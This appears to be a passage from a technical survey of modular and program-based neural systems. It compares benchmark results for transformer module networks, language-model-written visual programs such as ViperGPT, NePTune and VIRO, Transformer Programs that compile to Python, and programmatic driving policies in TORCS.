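Yamada, D'Amario and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Module Networks for Systematic Generalization in Visual Question Answering*, built modules from transformer layers, which update each image region's features with information from all the other regions. In their CLEVR experiments, each module is one layer, and the program determines which layers run and in what order. They compared this modular network with an ordinary 12-layer transformer that received the question, and with one that received the correct program as a list of symbols.

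| System | CLEVR | CLOSURE |
|---|---|---|
| transformer, question | 97.4% | 57.4% |
| transformer, correct program | 97.1% | 64.5% |
| transformer modules in a line | 98.0% | 90.9% |
| transformer modules in a tree | 97.9% | 95.4% |
| Vector-NMN | 98.0% | 94.4% |

The second row is the most useful comparison because that transformer had the same program as the modules. Giving the transformer the program as input added only 7 points, while using the program to choose the layers added at least 26 more.

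The result also weakens the case for narrow messages. These modules pass on 768 numbers for each of 150 regions and for one summary element, about 116,000 in all. That is roughly 900 times as many as Vector-NMN's modules pass on, yet these modules generalised at least as well. Narrow messages may have helped convolutional modules, but modules don't always need them to generalise well.

Yamada and colleagues then changed how the 26 operations share modules, keeping the modules in a line:

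| Assignment of operations | Modules | CLOSURE |
|---|---|---|
| one module for each operation | 26 | 90.9 ± 0.5% |
| groups of similar operations | 12 | 93.7 ± 0.6% |
| random groups | 12 | 93.0 ± 0.3% |
| by position in the program | 12 | 68.4 ± 1.8% |

In the last row, the first module always handles the first step and the second module the second step, whatever the operations are. Its low score shows that a module has to keep the same operations from one question to the next. But those operations need not have anything in common. The network with random groups came within a point of the one with meaningful groups, even though a module that handles, say, counting, "left of" and "green" has no sensible name. Of the experiments here, this one most directly tests whether structure has to be readable to help, and readability made almost no difference. The program was equally readable in both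 cases, so the result concerns only the modules.

The advantage was much smaller outside CLOSURE. On the swapped colours of CLEVR-CoGenT, the modules scored about 80%, between the two ordinary transformers (78.9% and 81.7%). Using image features from a detector trained on real photographs raised the scores of all four systems by 6 to 9 points, so better perception mattered more there than modules did. The group also wrote 200 questions about photographs that combine phrases from GQA in new ways. The tree-shaped modules scored 53.7%, against 52.2% for the transformer given programs and 47.7% for the one given questions. With only 200 questions, none of these differences is clear.

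### More recent tests and readable messages

Recent work on much simpler tasks also suggests that structure helps. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) trained three networks to compute a bell-shaped function of two numbers: one fully connected, one with a bottleneck and one with separate blocks. Only the network with separate blocks generalised well to inputs outside the training range, so narrowing the network with a bottleneck was not enough. Each block had learned a quadratic function of one input, which is the correct way to break down a function such as exp(−x₁² − x₂²).

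The separation has to fit the task. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) reviews evidence that undivided networks tend to need more examples as the effective number of input dimensions grows. On controlled benchmarks, the number of examples needed can stay constant for a modular network whose parts match those of the task. Such a match is easy to achieve when researchers generate the task from known parts, as they did for SQOOP and CLEVR, but much harder for questions that people write.

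Ruis and Lake (2022), in *Improving Systematic Generalization Through Modularity and Augmentation*, come closer to testing readable messages. Their system moves an agent around a grid in response to commands such as "push a circle cautiously". One module outputs the positions of the agent and its target, another a route, another the pushes or pulls, and the last rewrites the actions to fit the adverb. A person can read every message. The group also generated training data with 150 invented adverbs. The figures are percentages of action sequences that were entirely correct:

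| New combination | One network | One network, extra adverbs | Modules | Modules, extra adverbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cautiously", after five examples | 1.1 | 76.3 | 11.4 | 80.0 |
| "pull" with "while spinning" | 19.0 | 25.3 | 25.9 | 76.8 |
| yellow squares as the target | 30.1 | 22.9 | 59.7 | 59.7 |

Nearly all of the gain on "cautiously" came from the extra data. "Pull while spinning" required both the extra data and the modules, although its score of 76.8% varied by 27 points between runs. On yellow squares, the modules doubled the single network's score, but another group's model had already reached 99.9%. All four versions scored zero on a test where the target lay in a direction that never occurred in training.

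Ruis and Lake trained each module separately on correct inputs and outputs. The single network did not have these labels, so the modules' gains may come from them rather than from the readable messages. Subramanian and colleagues' results raise the same doubt. Step labels helped greatly with new questions on DROP, but on NLVR2 the more faithful networks did no better than the others.

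## Programs written by language models that call pretrained models

Almost every system so far had to learn its parser, its modules or both from thousands of examples. VisProg, which Gupta and Kembhavi (2022) introduced in *Visual Programming*, needs no training of its own. It prompts GPT-3, a large language model, with a few instructions and human-written programs for them, and GPT-3 writes a program in the same style for a new instruction. Each line calls one of 20 modules. Some are pretrained networks, such as an object detector or ViLT, which answers questions about pictures. Others are ordinary functions that crop a picture, count boxes or evaluate an expression. Gupta and Kembhavi wrote 31 example programs for GQA's questions about photographs, whereas Johnson and colleagues had used at least 9,000 to train their parser on CLEVR.

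In *ViperGPT*, Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023) let a language model, Codex, write ordinary Python. Codex receives a description of each available function, with its inputs and outputs, but not the code behind it. It does not receive the picture either, so it writes the program from the question alone, as the parsers of the first module networks did.

### Reading a program line by line

One of Surís and colleagues' examples asks for the drink with zero alcohol in a picture of several drinks. With shorter names, the program that Codex wrote looks like this:

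```
1  drinks = find("drink")
2  for drink in drinks:
3      name = simple_query(drink, "What is this?")
4      reply = llm_query("Is there alcohol in " + name + "?")
5      if reply == "no":
6          return drink
```

In line 1, a pretrained detector returns a box for each drink. A person can lay the boxes over the picture, much like an attention mask, and would notice if the detector had missed a bottle. Line 2 repeats the remaining steps for every box, however many there are. Line 3 sends the contents of one box to BLIP-2, a vision-language model that takes a picture and text and writes text in reply. A person can compare the name it returns with the picture, but nobody can follow how BLIP-2 arrived at that name.

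Line 4 passes GPT-3 only the name, not the picture. If a bottle contains alcohol-free beer and BLIP-2 returns only "beer", GPT-3 will probably answer "yes". Lines 5 and 6 are exact, and a programmer can find their weaknesses without running them. A reply of "No, it doesn't" fails the test in line 5, and if two drinks contain no alcohol, the program returns only the first.

Codex could also have written a much shorter program:

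```
return simple_query(image, "Which drink has no alcohol?")
```

This is valid too, but it is a bypass that leaves all the reasoning to BLIP-2. How much a person can learn from a run therefore depends on how finely the language model happens to divide the question. VisProg's programs for NLVR2, a dataset of true-or-false statements about pairs of photographs, use only two operations besides the final output. One asks ViLT a question about a single picture, and the other evaluates an expression that combines the answers. A VisProg program can ask ViLT how many black dogs there are, whereas the module network of Subramanian and colleagues had separate steps for finding dogs, keeping the black ones and counting them.

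Surís and colleagues write that their approach "guarantees faithfulness by construction". This is partly right, because the program computes the answer from the intermediate values, and the modules were not trained together on final answers, so none could learn to do another's task. But module-wise faithfulness also requires each module's output to be correct, and a pretrained detector can still miss a bottle.

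### Wider coverage and larger modules

Programs written in Python can handle many questions that a fixed list of operations can't. ViperGPT works out how many muffins each child can have by counting eight muffins and two children and then dividing. In a video, it can go through the frames until a boy drops his sparklers and then query a later frame. Conditionals also let a program branch on what a module returns, which partly makes up for the language model writing the program without seeing the image.

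In *NePTune*, Kamali and Kordjamshidi (2025) compared two systems that used the same vision-language model on human-written questions about CLEVR images. The system limited to logical formulas answered 68.5% of the questions correctly, while the one that could use full Python answered 87.7%.

Some of that gain probably came from more of the programs being runnable. In a separate test on 500 of these questions, GPT-4o wrote runnable programs 97% of the time for NePTune, but only 64% and 70% of the time for two systems with specialised logical languages. Language models have been trained on far more Python than specialised notation, so a more expressive language can also be easier for them to write. For the parsers of older module networks, a larger language made programs harder to write.

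The modules, meanwhile, have become far less transparent. The most successful count module of Subramanian and colleagues had fewer than 300 parameters. In *VIRO*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found that ViperGPT's vision models occupy 35 gigabytes of memory, not counting the language model that writes the programs.

It is also unclear how much the programs contributed to the early results. On a sample of GQA, VisProg scored 50.5% by taking a vote among five runs with different example programs. A single run with randomly chosen examples scored 48.2%, and ViLT alone scored 47.8%. ViperGPT scored 48.1% on GQA, compared with 44.7% for BLIP-2. In *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition*, Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun (2023) traced ViperGPT's gains over BLIP-2 to the choice of modules for each task. These gains disappeared with a more general selection. ViperGPT also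 kept much of its performance when they removed every module except BLIP-2, and when they removed only BLIP-2.

On some benchmarks, dividing a question into smaller questions in plain English worked significantly better than having a model write code, as in ViperGPT. English can express subtasks that no function covers, but no interpreter carries out each English step exactly as written.

### Graded scores instead of yes or no

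ViperGPT's programs make a series of hard decisions. If the detector misses an object in the first line, no later line can recover it. NePTune keeps its doubts for longer by giving each object a score. It draws a red box around an object, asks a vision-language model a question such as "Is the object in the red bounding box blue?", and computes

s = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

where a and b are the model's raw scores for the words "Yes" and "No". The program combines these scores with much the same formulas as Mao and colleagues' concept learner, so an object's score for "brown dog" is the smaller of its scores for "brown" and "dog". The concept learner needed a learned vector for every concept, whereas NePTune can ask about anything that fits in a sentence.

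Kamali and Kordjamshidi ran several vision-language models both alone and inside NePTune, which makes theirs one of the fairest tests of what a program adds. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Test | InternVL2.5-8B alone | with NePTune | Qwen2VL-7B alone | with NePTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR, all questions | 90.25 | 92.65 | 93.55 | 82.55 |
| CLEVR, counting | 74.60 | 87.10 | 87.50 | 70.16 |
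| CLEVR, comparing properties | 98.61 | 91.94 | 99.44 | 78.33 |
| finding a described object in CLEVR scenes | 27.00 | 91.00 | 21.00 | 71.00 |
| the same in photographs (Ref-Adv) | 76.13 | 78.08 | 81.07 | 80.93 |
| the same in images from a video game (Ref-GTA) | 6.95 | 69.69 | 1.75 | 68.87 |

The program helped InternVL count but made Qwen worse at almost everything on CLEVR. When Kamali and Kordjamshidi tested single concepts, they found that Qwen was poor at judging whether two marked objects were the same size (an F1 of 0.60), although it answered nearly all of CLEVR's comparison questions correctly when given them whole. Dividing a question into small steps can therefore discard a model's ability. Here, the program doesn't use Qwen's skill at whole comparisons and instead applies exact logic in Python to its weaker judgements.

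The two models may have failed on the video-game images mainly at writing down the coordinates of a box, which would make NePTune's impressive results there less meaningful. NePTune does not require this step, because a separate detector proposes the boxes. Florence-2, an end-to-end model that specialises in such tasks, scored 58.65% on the same images without a program.

On photographs, NePTune's program alone scored 71.57% using InternVL, almost five percentage points below InternVL alone. The 78.08% in the table includes an extra step, in which InternVL compares its own choice with the program's and selects one. It selected the program's choice in about 78% of cases. In the rest, the final answer came from InternVL end to end and has no steps to inspect, as with the recurrent network that Andreas and colleagues joined to their modules.

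Graded scores also make most of the calculation differentiable, so training on final answers can improve the vision model. With 1,000 training examples from the video game, a version of InternVL with about a billion parameters rose from 34.9% to 69.9% inside NePTune. The same model reached only 32.6% when fine-tuned without the program. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) applies a related idea to VisProg. DeepSeek-V3 writes the programs, and training progresses from those that call a vision model once to those that call one four times.

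This kind of training weakens the argument that the programs are faithful by construction, because modules trained on final answers can adapt to each other's mistakes, as the modules of the older networks did.

### Programs that can report that nothing matches

Most of these systems return a person when asked for the person to the left of the elephant, even if the picture contains no elephant. Detectors often propose a box for an object that is not there, and later steps treat it as real. ViperGPT instructs Codex to continue with the entire picture if a search finds nothing, which keeps the program from crashing but hides the failure.

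VIRO, the system of Park and colleagues, builds a check into its operators. If an operator finds nothing that passes, it returns an empty set, and the program stops and reports that there is no target. A person can see which step stopped it, and so whether the elephant was missing or merely stood on the wrong side. For spatial relations, the check is simple geometry. For the FIND operator, a second network called CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches a text, examines each box that the detector proposes:

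S = (1/K) · Σₖ exp(sim(I, l)/τ) / (exp(sim(I, l)/τ) + exp(sim(I, cₖ)/τ))

Here, I is the part of the picture inside the box, l is the label, c₁ to c_K are common categories used for comparison, sim is CLIP's measure of similarity, and τ is a constant. Each term is the probability of the label if cₖ were the only alternative. VIRO rejects the box if the average is below a threshold. CLIP gives familiar labels such as "person" higher scores, so Park and colleagues set a separate threshold for each label, using 5,000 pictures from another dataset.

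They tested the systems on descriptions of people in photographs, some of which matched nobody in the picture. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two success rates:

| System | Target present | Target absent | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViperGPT | 66.7% | 0.2% | 33.4% |
| VIRO | 71.9% | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, ordinary prompt | 94.7% | 3.1% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, told that there may be no target | 91.7% | 47.3% | 69.5% |

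With one sentence added to its prompt, Qwen, an end-to-end model, rejected false descriptions nearly as well as VIRO and was much better at finding people who were present. Park and colleagues group Qwen with models trained on this kind of data, an advantage VIRO did not have.

The checks account for a small part of VIRO's improvement over the detector alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 40.0%. Running the detector's boxes through VIRO's operators without the checks raised this to 56.8%, and the checks added another 4.3 points. Park and colleagues also modified NAVER, an earlier program-based system that keeps retrying until it finds something. Letting it stop without finding anything raised its balanced accuracy from 33.8% to 63.2%, slightly above VIRO's, although it found fewer of the people who were present. Allowing a program to return nothing seems to matter more than the method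 of checking.

### Repairing programs and training their writers

Language models also write faulty programs. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language Agent System for Compositional Reasoning*, give an example for the question "Do both the people have the same gender?" The program finds the people but crops the picture to the first person's box both times it asks for a gender, so it compares a girl with herself and answers "yes". Their system, VLAgent, inspects each program before running it and corrects faults like this one. In this case, it makes the program go through both boxes.

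VLAgent also checks the answer afterwards. Several detectors or question-answering models vote on the output of a step, and another network writes a caption of the whole picture. If GPT-3.5 finds clear evidence in the caption, the answer based on the caption replaces the program's. On GQA, with GPT-3.5 also writing the programs, program repair and the caption check together raised accuracy from 54.4% to 58.9%, and voting raised it further to 61.9%. Xu and colleagues did not separate the effect of repair from that of the caption check. This matters for interpretability because a repaired program still explains its answer, while an answer taken from the caption has little to do with the program.

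VIRO prevents many faults by allowing only a short list of operators. A validator checks every line before the program runs and sends any errors back to the language model to correct. When the small model Llama-3.1-8B wrote the programs, 0.34% of VIRO's failed, compared with about 40% of ViperGPT's. NePTune succeeded with Python, but it relied on much stronger language models, so a restricted language helps most when the model writing the programs is weak.

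Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Set Program Synthesizer*, train the writer instead. Their programs answer questions such as "Which soda has the least sugar?" by filtering, sorting, counting and comparing sets of objects. A vision-language model with 7 billion parameters first learns to imitate correct programs and then practises by reinforcement learning. Rewarding only correct answers would treat a program with one small mistake like a completely wrong one, so the group also compares the objects selected at each step with those selected by the correct program. If A and B are the two sets, the score for the step is

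J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A filter that returns two of the three sodas, and nothing else, scores 2/3.

Training with the step scores again improved both the programs and the answers. The model answered 93.8% of the questions in the group's own benchmark correctly, and 95.1% of its programs exactly matched the reference programs. When the reward depended only on answers, 86.1% of answers were right but only 79.5% of programs matched, so at least 6.6% of the questions got a right answer from a program that differed from the reference. Some of these programs may be equivalent to the reference programs, but others probably reached the right answer by accident, as happened when earlier parsers learned from answers alone.

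### Tracing failures

If inspection is useful, people should be able to tell whether a wrong answer came from a wrong program, a wrong module output or a missing operation. Gupta and Kembhavi tried this by reading about 100 VisProg runs for each of four tasks. On GQA, wrong programs were the most common cause of errors and affected 16% of the runs. On NLVR2, the weak point was the question-answering model, ViLT, and they estimated that a better one could improve accuracy by up to 24%.

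In another test, users read the steps of failed runs and then reworded their instructions, for instance by asking for a "kitchen appliance" instead of an "item". F1 rose from 63.7 to 75.7 on a task that required finding and naming things in pictures, and the share of correct results in image editing rose from 59.8% to 66.4%. This is some of the most practical evidence that readable steps are useful, but it probably overstates the benefit, because the rewording targeted failures on the same examples that produced the scores and there was no comparison with people who saw only the final result.

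Cheng and colleagues gave their programs the correct objects in place of the detector's output, and accuracy rose from 93.8% to 95.1%. Perception therefore accounts for 1.3 percentage points of error and faulty programs for the other 4.9. They nevertheless conclude that the bottleneck "has shifted from logic to perception", the opposite of what they measured. Faulty programs were a particular problem for complicated questions. For the most deeply nested ones, 13.4% of the programs were wrong.

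Kamali and Kordjamshidi report that NePTune's remaining errors also come mainly from the language model combining concepts incorrectly. In one failed program, the question for picking out a baby giraffe refers to the green box instead of the red one. The call also specifies pairs of objects instead of single objects, which stops the program. A programmer can find both mistakes by reading a single line.

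In *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (2026), models write one layer of code to recognise what is on the screen, a second to turn this into usable functions, and a third to play. Perception caused more of the problems here, and most failures in the second layer came from the first. In one game, the recognition code written by GLM-4.6V was 85% accurate but returned nothing on "game over" screens, and the functions built on it scored zero. The most common failure in the third layer was code that ran without errors but did nothing useful in the game.

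Missing operations are now harder to recognise, because a program can nearly always call something else instead. The game-playing models often did not use the recognition interface they had and wrote their own colour detectors, with guessed values that sometimes matched nothing on the screen. Kamali and Kordjamshidi show a ViperGPT program that compares the sizes of cubes by comparing their bounding boxes. It treats two equal cubes as different because one is farther away, and a reader who knows about perspective can see that the program lacks a proper test for size. If the program had used BLIP-2 to compare the cubes, the reader could not have seen this gap. VIRO had no operation for answering questions. To try it on GQA, Park and colleagues added a cropping operation and one called ASK, which sends a free-form question to BLIP-2. This increased VIRO's coverage, but nobody can follow how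 the ASK step produces its answer.

Surís and colleagues used a test that doesn't require labels for the modules' correct outputs. They replaced one module at a time with a default that carries no information, such as a find function that always returns the whole picture, and measured how far performance fell. The drop shows how much the answers depend on a module, but not how often the module is right.

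### Programs and end-to-end models

The comparisons published in 2025 and 2026 give very different results depending on the task:

| Task | Program-based system | End-to-end model |
|---|---|---|
| questions about photographs (GQA) | VLAgent, 61.9% | Phi-3.5, 72.7% |
| finding a described person (RefCOCO) | VIRO, 71.9% | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 94.3% |
| questions about videos (NExT-QA) | VLAgent, 74.1% | VideoLLaMA3-7B, 72.2% |
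| human-written questions about CLEVR scenes | NePTune, 87.7% | InternVL2.5-8B, 86.0% |
| questions about sets of objects | Cheng and colleagues, 93.8% | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 42.1% |

The end-to-end models scored clearly higher on the two tasks that depend most on recognising things in ordinary photographs. The lead on videos is too small to distinguish from chance, because Xu and colleagues used 1,493 questions and each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points.

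The large gap in the last row needs to be interpreted very cautiously, because Cheng and colleagues trained their model on 80,000 examples from the benchmark and did not train Qwen on any. More than half of the benchmark also started as programs, which the group turned into pictures and questions, so the system's operations were bound to cover those questions, as with CLEVR. Lack of knowledge about the products does not explain Qwen's low score, however, because it received the same facts about them, such as their sugar content, as the program-based system.

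VLAgent's lead on NLVR2 has a similar weakness. VLAgent scored 74.1%, compared with 64.5% for the best end-to-end model tested. But three of the six end-to-end models scored below 50% on this true-or-false test, which suggests that they could not handle pairs of pictures properly. Gupta and Kembhavi had already reported 76.3% in 2022 for a version of ViLT trained on the dataset.

All the end-to-end models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not cover the best models of late 2026. Xu and colleagues also tested GPT-5, but only on five example videos. VLAgent answered four of the questions correctly and the stronger version of GPT-5 answered two, but five videos are far too few to support a conclusion.

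Surís and colleagues expected their system to improve along with its modules, and it should. But a stronger vision-language model also answers more questions correctly without a program, and Qwen's results in NePTune show that adding a program can then make results worse. Such a model can also call image tools or write code while it reasons, so the two kinds of system are less distinct than they were in 2023. It makes more sense to ask what an explicit program adds to a given model than to compare the two kinds.

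*Vis2State* (November 2026) comes closest to answering this for a current model. It compares five configurations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on four sets of visual puzzles. In one, the model reasons in writing and answers directly, while in others it can use five image-inspection tools, run Python, or do both. In the full system, the model also writes an explicit description of the problem, called a state, for its code to operate on. The full system was the most accurate on all four sets. The explicit structure therefore still helped when the model had tools, at least for puzzles that a program can solve from a correct description.

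As of late 2026, whether programs have an advantage over end-to-end models seems to depend on the task. Programs still help with puzzles, and in slightly older tests they helped some models with counting and set operations. End-to-end models are better at recognising and locating things in photographs, leading by about 11 points on GQA and 22 on RefCOCO, with no sign of a reversal. None of these studies tests the very strongest models, so it is still unclear whether those models make programs unnecessary for counting and puzzles too.

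The explicit state in *Vis2State* resembles the table of objects that NS-VQA passes to its fixed symbolic executor, except that the model selects what to record for each problem. The state can therefore include properties, such as scratches, that a fixed table has no column for. A person can compare the state with the picture and check the code that uses it, but the selection itself happens inside the network. The model may well select the wrong things. When it answered PuzzleVQA, one of the four sets, directly and without tools, 43.6% of its errors were in representing the problem or reasoning about it, which suggests that it has difficulty identifying the relations behind visual patterns.

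## Transformers and control policies restricted to readable programs

Every system described so far relies on at least one neural network that nobody can read, and code written by language models usually calls several. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) tried to make the whole trained model readable. They restricted a transformer during training so that a fixed procedure can convert it into Python code that gives the same outputs.

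A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, such as words or digits, and keeps a list of numbers for each position. Attention heads move information between positions, and feed-forward layers compute something new at each position separately. In an ordinary transformer, all these parts add their results to the same list of numbers, where the results overlap. A Transformer Program works differently:

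- Each part writes its result to a place of its own, as a named variable with at most k possible values, and reads only a few chosen variables.
- An attention head has a matching rule, which pairs each value of one variable with exactly one value of another. The head copies a value from the nearest position that satisfies the rule, or from the first position if none does. A second type of head adds up the matches, so it can count.
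- A feed-forward layer reads two variables and acts as a lookup table, with k² entries if both are categories.

As with a parser, gradients cannot pass through the discrete choices of variables and rules, so Friedman and colleagues used Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the scores of the alternatives before applying a softmax. Early in training, a head may therefore read a mixture of several variables. A temperature setting then falls from 3.0 to 0.01, which pushes nearly all the weight onto one alternative. The conversion to Python keeps only the most likely one.

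One of their smallest programs handles sequences of alternating letters and numbers that end in a letter. It should return the number that followed the same letter earlier on, so the correct output for a1b2b2a is 1. Shortened and with simpler names, the code looks like this:

```
def rule_1(position, other_position):
    if position == 2: return other_position == 1
    if position == 3: return other_position == 2
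    ...
previous = copy(tokens, rule_1)

def rule_2(token, other_previous):
    if token == "a": return other_previous == "a"
    if token == "b": return other_previous == "b"
    ...
answer = copy(tokens, rule_2)
```

The first head stores, at each position, the token just before it. At the final "a", the second head selects a position whose stored token is also "a". Only the position of the 1 matches, so the head copies 1. The program made no mistakes on the test set, although position 9 looks back to position 0 instead of position 8. A reader can work out from the code that this is harmless, because position 9 always holds a letter and the second head needs only the tokens that come before numbers.

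On seven algorithmic tasks with short inputs, the best Transformer Programs got at least 98.4% of tokens right on six and 75.7% on the seventh, which ranks tokens by frequency. Ordinary transformers did better on most tasks, but not on those based on counting, where the special counting heads probably helped the programs. Both kinds of model got worse when the maximum length and vocabulary size rose from 8 to 16, but the Transformer Programs declined much more and were over 50 points behind in the hardest setting.

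The restriction seemed to do little harm to performance on natural language tasks. The program reached an F1 of 76.1 at finding names of people, places and organisations in news text, compared with 70.5 for an ordinary small transformer. The two scored within a point of each other on three of four text classification datasets, but a simple classifier that ignores word order came within about two points of both, so those datasets are hardly a test of what a transformer adds. On the fourth, where the task is to sort questions by type, the program scored 85.6% and the ordinary transformer 88.6%.

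To find out why the programs failed on longer inputs, Friedman and colleagues studied the task of reversing a sequence. A correct program needs only two layers with one attention head each, but training from a random start reached about 24% accuracy at length 16. They then set the heads' variables and matching rules and the feed-forward layer's inputs by hand, and trained the rest. Two of three runs reached 99.9%, and the third reached 80.8%. The restricted model can therefore represent the solution, but training rarely finds it, so the failure is an optimisation error rather than an approximation error.

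The restriction rules out some convenient operations. Because each value matches exactly one other value, a single head cannot select "all tokens smaller than this one", an operation that many hand-written sorting programs use. When Friedman and colleagues allowed several matches per value in preliminary experiments, the models performed about as well but were harder to understand.

### Scoring whole answers

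A score for single tokens can hide a lot of wrong answers. If each of six digits is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole answer is right only 53% of the time. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained 2,160 Transformer Programs on nine tasks and scored complete answers too. They then tried to improve the results, mainly by changing the training data, and searched for inputs that the improved models still got wrong:

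| Task | Tokens correct | Whole answers correct | Whole answers, improved version | Wrong answer found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| count each value | 100% | 100% | 100% | no |
| sort | 100% | 100% | 100% | no |
| reverse | 99.96% | 99.79% | 99.79% | yes |
| check brackets, one type | 99.89% | 98.60% | 98.60% | yes |
| check brackets, two types | 99.35% | 95.75% | 96.50% | yes |
| count values with equal counts | 98.41% | 97.45% | 100% | no |
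| rank by frequency | 82.89% | 16.45% | 57.60% | yes |
| add, with position hints | 91.52% | 39.66% | 84.22% | yes |
| add | 75.12% | 2.73% | 76.30% | yes |

These are the best programs rather than typical ones. On the task of counting values with equal counts, for example, five runs of the improved version scored between 32% and 100%. The improved ranking score is also hard to compare with the original because it comes from a larger model that still used soft choices and was evaluated on a test with more ties.

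Readable code was most useful for the counting task. The original program had a perfect test score, but an automatic search found that it returned six for an input of seven 4s. The code showed that the attention head had counted seven correctly, but the final classifier could only output labels from one to six because no training example had required a seven. Such examples are rare, since a random sequence of seven values from six symbols is all one value only once in 46,656 times. After Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts, five retrained models answered all 335,922 possible inputs correctly.

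The ranking program was much harder to understand. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the answer should be 4, 3, 1, but the program returned 4, 4, 1. At the second position, one head correctly counted four 4s. Without this count, the classifier gave answer 3 a score of 15.894 and answer 4 a score of 15.797. The count lowered the score for 3 by 8.584 and the score for 4 by only 1.445, so the program chose 4. A person can trace the mistake to this single pair of learned weights, but the weights have no meaning that would explain their values. The program has more than 2,000 lines and 96 attention and feed-forward components, and Lee and colleagues did not recover its full algorithm.

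Forcing every choice to be discrete could also reduce accuracy. One addition model got 90.5% of whole answers right while its choices were still soft. The Python program extracted from it at that point got only 14.2% right, and after further training towards discrete choices, the figure was 56.1%. The Stack Neural Module Network had lost only about three points when Hu and colleagues made it run one module at a time, but it had far fewer choices to make discrete. Lee and colleagues also implemented changes that Lai-Dang, Kang and Son had proposed in 2025 as Adaptive Transformer Programs, and average token accuracy on ranking fell from 81.8% to 65.0%.

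An alternative is to train an ordinary transformer and then look for a program in it. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate a small transformer into RASP, a language whose operations correspond to attention and feed-forward layers. The translation is exact if linear operations can replace all of the transformer's normalisation steps, which rescale the numbers at each position. However, the program's size grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the researchers remove everything that has little effect on the output and accept the shorter program if it matches the original model's complete output on at least 90% of inputs.

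This often produced a short, readable program when the transformer also worked on inputs longer than those in training, but it did not succeed when the transformer failed on them. Huang and colleagues suggest that the transformers that failed use more entangled mechanisms, although the method might also have missed a readable program. So for at least some simple tasks, training can produce a readable algorithm even when the transformer isn't restricted to readable programs.

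### Programs that drive a car

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule that chooses an action from what the system has observed so far. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) replaced the usual neural policy with a short program. They tested it in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, where the policy sets the steering and acceleration from 29 sensors.

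Their language has arithmetic, an operation called peek that returns a past sensor reading, and one called fold that combines a series of readings, for instance into a sum. Because this allows far too many programs to search, they also wrote a template, or sketch. It permits only if-statements that switch between PID controllers, a standard tool in engineering. A PID controller corrects an error in proportion to its current size, its recent total and its rate of change. The search found this program for acceleration, rewritten here in plainer notation:

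```
if -0.001 < track_position < 0.001:
    target = 0.44
else:
    target = 0.40
acceleration = 3.97 * (target - rpm)
             + 0.01 * (sum of the last five values of target - rpm)
             + 48.79 * (previous rpm - rpm)
```

The program sets a slightly higher target engine speed (rpm) when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, and does not use 27 of the sensors. Verma and colleagues could also prove properties of the program automatically, for example that the acceleration stays between −54.53 and 53.03 for all reasonable sensor readings. These bounds have little practical use in TORCS, which cuts off extreme values anyway, but the verification tools of the time could not handle a neural policy as large as theirs.

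A small change to a program can send the car into a wall, so the total reward is a poor guide for the search. Verma and colleagues therefore trained a neural policy first and searched for a program that imitates it, by minimising

d(e) = Σ ‖e(h) − n(h)‖

where e(h) is the program's action after the history of observations h, n(h) is the neural policy's action, and the sum covers a collection of histories. The program soon gets the car into situations that the neural policy never reaches. After each round, the group let the program drive a lap, recorded what the neural policy would have done at each point, and added these cases to the collection. Without this step, or without the sketch, the search found no program that could finish a lap within twelve hours.

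The program was slower than its neural teacher, taking 13% longer per lap on an easy track and 45% longer on a harder one, Aalborg. But it finished all four tracks it had not trained on, while the neural policy crashed on every one. It also steered more smoothly and coped better with faulty sensors. When the two sensors it depended on failed half the time, it drove 1,976 metres on the easy track before crashing, compared with 21 metres for the neural policy.

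This looked like strong evidence that readable programs generalise better, until Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suggested that the programs had succeeded on new tracks because they drove slowly. The reward for the neural policy was

β · V cos θ − |V sin θ| − V|d|

where V is the car's speed, θ its angle to the track and d its distance from the centre. They lowered β from 1 to 0.5, which makes speed less attractive compared with staying on course. The table gives lap times in minutes and seconds, with the share of the cautious policies that finished each new track:

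| Track | Program | Neural policy, β = 1 | Neural policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| easy track (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (76%) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (69%) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine 2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (100%) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (100%) |

After training on Aalborg, the cautious neural policies were faster than the program and transferred just as well. But the transfer rates include only runs that had learned to finish their training track, which was 13 of 30 on the easy track and 4 of 15 on Aalborg. The neural method was therefore unreliable, but the crashes in 2018 were not due to an inherent weakness of neural policies.

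Rajabpour and colleagues found something similar in Karel, a grid world in which an agent moves around and collects markers. They tested a simple network that received only its own last action and sparse observations like those the programs used. When the grid grew to 100 by 100, the network scored perfectly on four of five tasks and the programs on two. Limiting what the network could observe seems to have helped it generalise, even though its policy was not a readable program.

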